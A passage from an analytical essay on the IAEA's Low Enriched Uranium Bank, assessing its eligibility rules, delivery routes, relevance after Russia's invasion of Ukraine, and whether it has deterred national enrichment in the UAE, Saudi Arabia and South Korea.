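Governments have cut off reactor fuel for political reasons before, but often to countries that the bank's rules would have excluded. In 1978, after India's 1974 nuclear test, the United States passed a law requiring customers to put all their nuclear work under safeguards, and Washington eventually stopped supplying India's Tarapur power station. The same law held up American-enriched fuel for South Africa's Koeberg station. Neither country had the comprehensive safeguards agreement that the bank requires, and India still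 has none. Both also found other suppliers. Iran does not qualify for the bank's fuel either.

The exclusion is intentional, and some critics wanted tighter rules. In *Assurance of Nuclear Fuel Supply*, Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of IAEA safeguards, objected that the draft rules covered only the diversion of declared material. He wanted the agency to confirm that it had no sign of undeclared material either, and would have preferred to require the Additional Protocol. The rules the Board adopted do not require it.

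Goldschmidt also doubted that the IAEA's director general could tell whether a disruption qualified. The agency does not know what fuel contracts say, and the contracts usually leave disputes to arbitrators, who can take months or years. The director general would also have to confirm that the state had looked for other suppliers and found none. Power companies often hold some fuel in stock, but a slow decision could outlast it and leave a reactor idle.

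Misunderstanding may have discouraged some governments. Ta (2012), a Vietnamese specialist, reported that most people at seminars on the subject in the developing world sincerely believed that users would have to renounce enrichment. Ta had believed it too, until the IAEA pointed out that no such rule existed, and still wondered whether the agency could stay independent of powerful supplier states. Such views may have reduced goodwill toward the bank, but a government facing a shutdown would presumably read the terms and find no requirement to renounce enrichment.

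The dispute over consent rights strengthens Ta's doubt. In 2009 ElBaradei said that the IAEA would buy uranium only from sellers whose conditions did not conflict with the bank's purpose, so that it could supply an eligible state without seeking anyone's consent. Some supplier governments later argued that the agency would need their consent before transferring the uranium. The IAEA's secretariat refused, because a supplier's veto would have defeated the bank's purpose.

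The supply agreement makes the uranium subject to whatever conditions the IAEA needs to meet its obligations to the states where the material originated or was processed, which leaves some room for argument. According to Rauf, a 2012 internal IAEA note interpreted this as referring to the agency's own statute and the Board's criteria, with no national veto. A supplier government might read it differently, but whether it would insist on that reading would become clear only after a real request. Rauf thought it safest to buy directly from governments, because companies might not be able to supply uranium free of such conditions. The IAEA instead held an open tender and bought from two companies, Orano and Kazatomprom.

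Delivery is another difficulty. According to Rauf, the customer takes ownership at the Ulba plant and is responsible from then on for transport and any nuclear accident. Kazakhstan is landlocked, and the usual railway route runs several thousand kilometres across Russia to St Petersburg. Under a 2015 agreement, Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company, must let the IAEA's uranium through promptly and without interference. The agency also has a transit agreement with China. Orano's 2019 shipment to the bank travelled by sea to Russia and then by rail, and took more than four weeks. The IAEA official in charge, quoted by Jawerth, said the shipment gave the agency confidence in the route, but that was before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

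No state is known to have got far enough in the process to encounter these weaknesses in the promise, so they do not explain why the bank has gone unused. They could still discourage a state from relying on the bank, and they would matter a good deal if one applied.

### The break with Russian fuel

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came closer than any other event since 2019 to the kind of crisis the bank's founders had in mind. Russia was the world's largest supplier of enrichment and made the fuel assemblies for most Russian-designed reactors. Ukraine had 15 Russian-designed reactors, and five EU countries now have 19 in total.

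The owners of these Russian-designed reactors mainly lacked finished fuel from another manufacturer. The reactors use hexagonal fuel assemblies, while most Western reactors use square ones. Regulators must approve any new design before a plant can use it, and the plant often first tests a few assemblies in the reactor for several years. Enriched uranium was easier to replace because Urenco and Orano could supply it.

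Ukraine had begun replacing Russian fuel before the 2022 invasion. It started testing assemblies from the American company Westinghouse in 2005, and by 2022 several of its larger reactors were using them. After the invasion, the state operator, Energoatom, stopped buying Russian fuel and ordered Westinghouse assemblies for all its reactors. Its two smallest reactors, at the Rivne plant, needed a different assembly that Westinghouse was not yet supplying. The first of these went into a Rivne reactor in September 2023.

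The European Union broke with Russian nuclear fuel more slowly. It did not ban the fuel, and Russia kept delivering it. Several utilities built up stocks of Russian assemblies while they signed contracts with Westinghouse or the French company Framatome and waited for regulators to approve the replacements. The Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) found that utilities had made significant progress in moving away from Russian supply but eliminating what remained was still a challenge.

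Kazakhstan has helped with this through ordinary trade. According to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan to Supply Uranium for Czech Nuclear Power Plants*, Kazatomprom has agreed to supply, over seven years, about a third of the uranium for Westinghouse fuel assemblies at Temelín, a Czech plant with two Russian-designed reactors. In 2025 Kazakhstan was a close second to Canada as a source of uranium for both European and American utilities, according to World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation*.

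The bank would not have helped Ukraine or EU utilities. Ukraine would have failed the requirement that a state have no other supplier, because Western companies were willing to sell to it, and EU utilities were still receiving Russian fuel. Ukraine might also have been excluded over safeguards. The bank excludes states with safeguards issues before the Board, and the war's effect on safeguards in Ukraine has been on the Board's agenda since March 2022. It would be perverse to hold a Russian occupation against Ukraine, but the rule makes no exception for it.

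Even if the IAEA had waived all these conditions, the bank could have refuelled only three of Ukraine's larger reactors, once. The uranium would have had to cross Russia, which was attacking Ukraine, or take a longer route through China to reach Westinghouse's factory in Sweden. Extra uranium would also have made no difference to a reactor until the factory had an approved assembly for it. The 2005 group had good reasons for preferring hexafluoride to finished assemblies, but this choice meant the bank could not help with fabrication, the stage at which Russia's customers were most dependent on Russia.

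The bank could have been useful if Western enrichment had run out. The price of enrichment roughly tripled between early 2022 and 2024, but utilities could still buy it. Governments responded by paying for new plants. Bellona, a Norwegian environmental group, reported that the US Department of Energy allocated $2.7 billion in January 2026 to expand enrichment, with Orano's American arm among the recipients. The crisis therefore supports Glaser's explanation, though a sudden Russian embargo on European customers, which never came, would have been a harsher test of the market.

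### The Russian, British and American assurances

Three other arrangements promise emergency supply, and all of them are older than the LEU Bank.

| Arrangement | What it offers | Who controls the supply | In effect since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angarsk reserve | 120 tonnes of LEU | Russia, which has authorised the IAEA in advance to pass it on | February 2011 |
| UK Nuclear Fuel Assurance | A promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts | British government | March 2011 |
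| American Assured Fuel Supply | About 230 tonnes of LEU, diluted from surplus military uranium | US government | August 2011 |
| IAEA LEU Bank | 90 tonnes of LEU | IAEA | October 2019 |

No country is known to have used the LEU Bank or the Russian, American or British schemes in an emergency, although the three national schemes began at least eight years earlier. Their terms differ, which helps to separate the possible explanations. Russia dealt with consent rights at Angarsk from the outset, and it would deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg, so a customer would not have to arrange transport across Russia. The American reserve is more than twice the size of the LEU Bank, and the British scheme has no stockpile. If a flaw specific to the LEU Bank were keeping customers away, some of them might have turned to one of the other schemes. The more likely cause, common to all four,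 is that commercial suppliers still sell to nearly everyone who would qualify.

This comparison has a limit, because a government that distrusts the big suppliers has little reason to rely on reserves they control. Ukraine, for example, joined the international enrichment centre at Angarsk, where the Russian reserve is also stored, according to the trade publication NS Energy. When Russia invaded, both were in the country that Ukraine needed protection from.

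## Whether the bank has slowed the spread of enrichment

An unused reserve could still discourage enrichment, since a government might decide not to build a plant because it knew the uranium was there. The bank has had this effect only if at least one government was inclined to enrich, partly for fear of losing foreign fuel, and the bank eased that fear enough to change its decision. The bank might also affect governments that only claim to have this fear, by making the excuse harder to believe. Because it does not require countries to give up enrichment, it has no other obvious way to influence who enriches.

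### The motives a reserve can affect

The 2005 expert group listed four kinds of reason for building a national enrichment plant, apart from wanting weapons material. According to the IAEA report, an international supply assurance would address the first two, and other inducements, not necessarily nuclear, would address the third. The report offers no remedy for the fourth. The table compares these motives, and the weapons option, with what the bank provides.

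| Motive | What the bank offers |
|---|---|
| Dependence on foreign suppliers, including a shortage of foreign currency | Emergency uranium, but at the full market price |
| Bad experience with suppliers, or low confidence in them | A source that no single government controls |
| National prestige and industrial spin-offs | Nothing |
| Lower production costs and a commercial edge | Nothing |
| A weapons option | Nothing |

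The group was too optimistic about the first motive, at least for this bank, because a country short of foreign currency gains little from a reserve that charges the market price. Distrust of suppliers is therefore the only motive the bank addresses well, but two of the countries with the best-known grounds for distrust, India and Iran, cannot meet its safeguards conditions. The group also warned that even a very lucrative share in a multinational plant might not dissuade a country determined to acquire weapons, and the bank offers much less than such a share.

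### The number of countries that enrich

In 2015 Rauf listed commercial enrichment plants in China, France, Russia and the United States, and those run by Urenco, whose European plants are in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. He also listed small-scale plants in Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran, Japan and Pakistan. That makes 13 countries, or 14 with North Korea, which he left out.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that 14 countries were enriching uranium, nine of them with nuclear weapons, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank. The total matches Rauf's, but probably by coincidence. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, so the think tank must have counted Israel, which is not on Rauf's list. That leaves five countries without weapons, while Rauf listed six. The missing one is probably Iran, because the think tank said in the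 same article that force had put Iranian enrichment "back in the box". If so, Iran is the only country to have left the list since 2015, and it left because of air strikes.

No country is known to have started enriching for the first time since the Board approved the bank in December 2010. North Korea showed a centrifuge plant to visiting American scientists the month before the vote. Argentina reopened an old plant in 2015.

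Those 16 years without a newcomer are weak evidence that the bank worked, because newcomers were rare before it too. Only Iran and North Korea joined the list in the two decades before the vote, or about one country per decade. If newcomers appear at random at that rate, there is about a 50% chance of seeing none in the seven years since the bank received its uranium, even if the bank had no effect. For the 16 years since the vote, the chance is about 20%.

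Other things also discouraged new enrichment plants in this period. The Fukushima accident came three months after the vote. Japan shut down its reactors, Germany decided to close its own, and by 2018 the spot price of enrichment had fallen by roughly three-quarters. A new national plant would have had to compete with very cheap foreign enrichment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group tightened its rules on enrichment exports in 2011, and the United States used its cooperation agreements to discourage its partners from enriching.

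Most countries building their first nuclear power stations in these years, including Belarus, Turkey, Bangladesh and Egypt, chose Russian reactors. The Arms Control Association notes that Rosatom prefers contracts that include fuel for the life of the reactor. A country with such a contract has little commercial reason to enrich uranium, with or without the reserve in Kazakhstan.

Statistical work can help show why countries acquire enrichment, but it reveals little about the bank's effect, for which individual countries' decisions are better evidence. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach's Nuclear Latency dataset, published in 2015, records enrichment and reprocessing plants around the world from 1939 to 2012, so researchers can compare countries that built such plants with those that did not. But it ends seven years before the bank received any uranium. Even with an updated version, there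 are so few newcomers that researchers would struggle to separate the bank's effect from that of Fukushima or cheap enrichment.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave $10 million to the bank, built four reactors and has no enrichment plant, so it looks at first like the bank's best success. In its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, it made a legally binding commitment not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel and to rely on the international fuel market, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a US-Saudi Arabia Nuclear Agreement Could Mean*. American officials came to call such a commitment the "gold standard".

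The bank was probably not the cause, because the UAE announced the policy in April 2008, more than two years before the Board approved the bank and eleven years before the first uranium arrived. The prospect of a bank may have helped a little, since the UAE thought the idea worth paying for. But a government that had already decided to buy its fuel abroad would also have wanted a back-up.

The UAE's commitment not to enrich uranium depends partly on the terms its neighbours get. Its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States lets it seek new terms if Washington gives another non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East a better deal, and Saudi Arabia may now have one.

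### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia and the United States signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026 after more than a decade of intermittent talks. Earlier rounds had stalled because Saudi Arabia would not accept the Additional Protocol or give up enrichment and reprocessing. The Trump administration dropped both demands. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, predicted on 3 December that the agreement would take effect later that month, but that the next Congress, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, could make implementation difficult.

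The agreement does not itself authorise enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments will first conduct a two-year joint study and may then agree in writing to allow it. The limit would initially be 5% uranium-235 and could rise to 20% after a second study. One scholar at the Center on Global Energy Policy concludes that Washington has an effective veto, and that the current administration is unlikely to complete the necessary steps before it leaves office.

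Two confidential side letters may contain further terms. The Wall Street Journal has reported that if the study concludes against an American-built plant, Saudi Arabia could pursue its own programme after ten years or find another supplier. The published text does not ban enrichment, although President Trump wrote the day after announcing the deal that "there will be no enrichment of material", as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*.

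Saudi Arabia's stated reasons have little to do with fear of a supply cut-off. In 2023 its energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, said the kingdom would develop the "entire nuclear fuel cycle" and make fuel for its own use and "of course, for export". In the remarks quoted by the Arms Control Association, he did not mention unreliable suppliers or the LEU Bank. Another AGSI analysis attributes the Saudi position to pride, national interest and sovereignty, and to the country's uranium deposits, which Riyadh sees no reason to let others enrich. It adds that an independent fuel cycle could eventually serve as a hedge in defence strategy.

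The commercial case for Saudi enrichment is weak. Saudi Arabia plans two large reactors, and a joint IAEA and Nuclear Energy Agency publication described mining some of its uranium as "severely uneconomic". Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement* finds that the kingdom has no near-term commercial or programme need for enrichment. It proposes that the Saudis invest in an enrichment operation in the United States. This is closer to the shared ownership that Yudin thought would attract customers than to a fuel reserve.

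A newcomer with two planned reactors, like Saudi Arabia, is the kind of customer the bank could help most, because the bank's stock could meet much of its fuel needs. Yet Saudi Arabia held out for the option to enrich, and The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) reports that this greatly complicated its reactor project. A government concerned mainly with keeping reactors running would probably have given up that option to get them built sooner.

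### South Korea

South Korea is a harder case for sceptics of the bank, because its president has given a supply-based reason for wanting enrichment. In December 2025 Lee Jae-myung said he had told Trump that about 30% of the country's enriched uranium came from Russia. Financial News' *Lee Jae Myung Reveals for the First Time* (2025) puts Russia's share of the country's enrichment at 34%, France's at 36%, Britain's at 25% and China's at 5%. Lee said Trump replied by proposing a 50-50 joint enrichment business. Lee also said a plant's location would not matter much if South Korea could manage enrichment autonomously.

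The bank does little to reduce this kind of dependence. South Korea has about 26 reactors, and if each uses about 20 tonnes of enriched uranium a year, the bank's whole stock would replace the Russian share for only about six months. South Korea also would not qualify for it while French and British companies were willing to sell. Buying more from those companies, or from the United States, as Seoul is considering, would reduce its reliance on Russia more directly.

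Fuel supply also explains only part of South Korea's interest in enrichment. In Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025), the national security adviser said that Seoul sought enrichment and reprocessing "solely for economic and industrial reasons" and denied any link to weapons. In *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, Davenport (2025) reports that the government wants the option of supplying fuel for the reactors it builds abroad. She also describes an active debate in South Korea about acquiring nuclear weapons, although Lee opposes acquiring them. Neither Lee nor Wi mentioned the LEU Bank in the remarks that Financial News reported.

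The United States has expressed support for South Korean enrichment but has not yet approved it. The two countries' 2015 agreement set up a joint commission that could approve enrichment below 20%. In November 2025 the White House went further and said it "supports the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing. The two governments first met on security cooperation, including nuclear issues, in early June 2026, and the talks have effectively stalled since. Ji (2026), in *Seoul’s deal with Trump now hinges on two powers in Washington*, reports that South Korea's National Security Office blames the stall on delays in the investments Seoul promised as part of the same deal.

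The treatment of South Korea and Saudi Arabia is also used in each country to argue for enrichment rights. According to the AGSI analysis, Riyadh objects to renouncing enrichment when partners such as South Korea did not have to. In July 2026, The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) used the Saudi agreement to press for the same rights for South Korea. The 2005 group's list does not separately include wanting what another country has been allowed, though prestige comes close. A fuel reserve cannot satisfy that wish, and each new concession strengthens it. Arms Control Association's *Nonproliferation Risks of the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) warns that more states may now seek enrichment and cite civilian needs.

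### Whether the bank exposes a pretext

Defenders of the bank can concede most of this and still make the older argument that a secure foreign supply makes a national enrichment plant harder to justify. If a government builds one anyway, others can press for inspections or apply sanctions sooner. The bank would then help even if it never dissuaded anyone who wanted a weapon.

This is the best argument for the bank's effect on enrichment, but it works only against a government that cites insecure fuel supply as its excuse to enrich and could use the bank. Iran has used that excuse but cannot draw on the bank, so it can fairly reply that the reserve gives it no security. Saudi Arabia could probably meet the safeguards conditions, but it cites exports and its own uranium as reasons to enrich. South Korea worries about Russia's share of its supply, which the bank is too small to replace.

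Outsiders can also often judge a country's stated reason for enriching uranium without the bank. Brookings doubts the Saudi case for enrichment because the country has no commercial or programme need for it. The same argument could have been made in 2005, before the bank existed. The bank adds to this argument mainly in the case of the few countries that can show their suppliers are unreliable.

The argument is weaker still because the bank doesn't require its users to give up enrichment. If it did, a government's refusal to join would be some evidence of its intentions, though some governments would refuse on principle. Without that condition, a government's attitude to the bank is little evidence either way. Building an enrichment plant doesn't prove that a government wants weapons either. The 2005 group itself pointed out that a country might want technology or sales.

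Governments do not always act on suspicion, even when it is well founded. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said on American television in 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, Saudi Arabia would do the same "as soon as possible." The Trump administration acknowledged his statements in its assessment for Congress but still sent lawmakers an agreement that could lead to Saudi enrichment.
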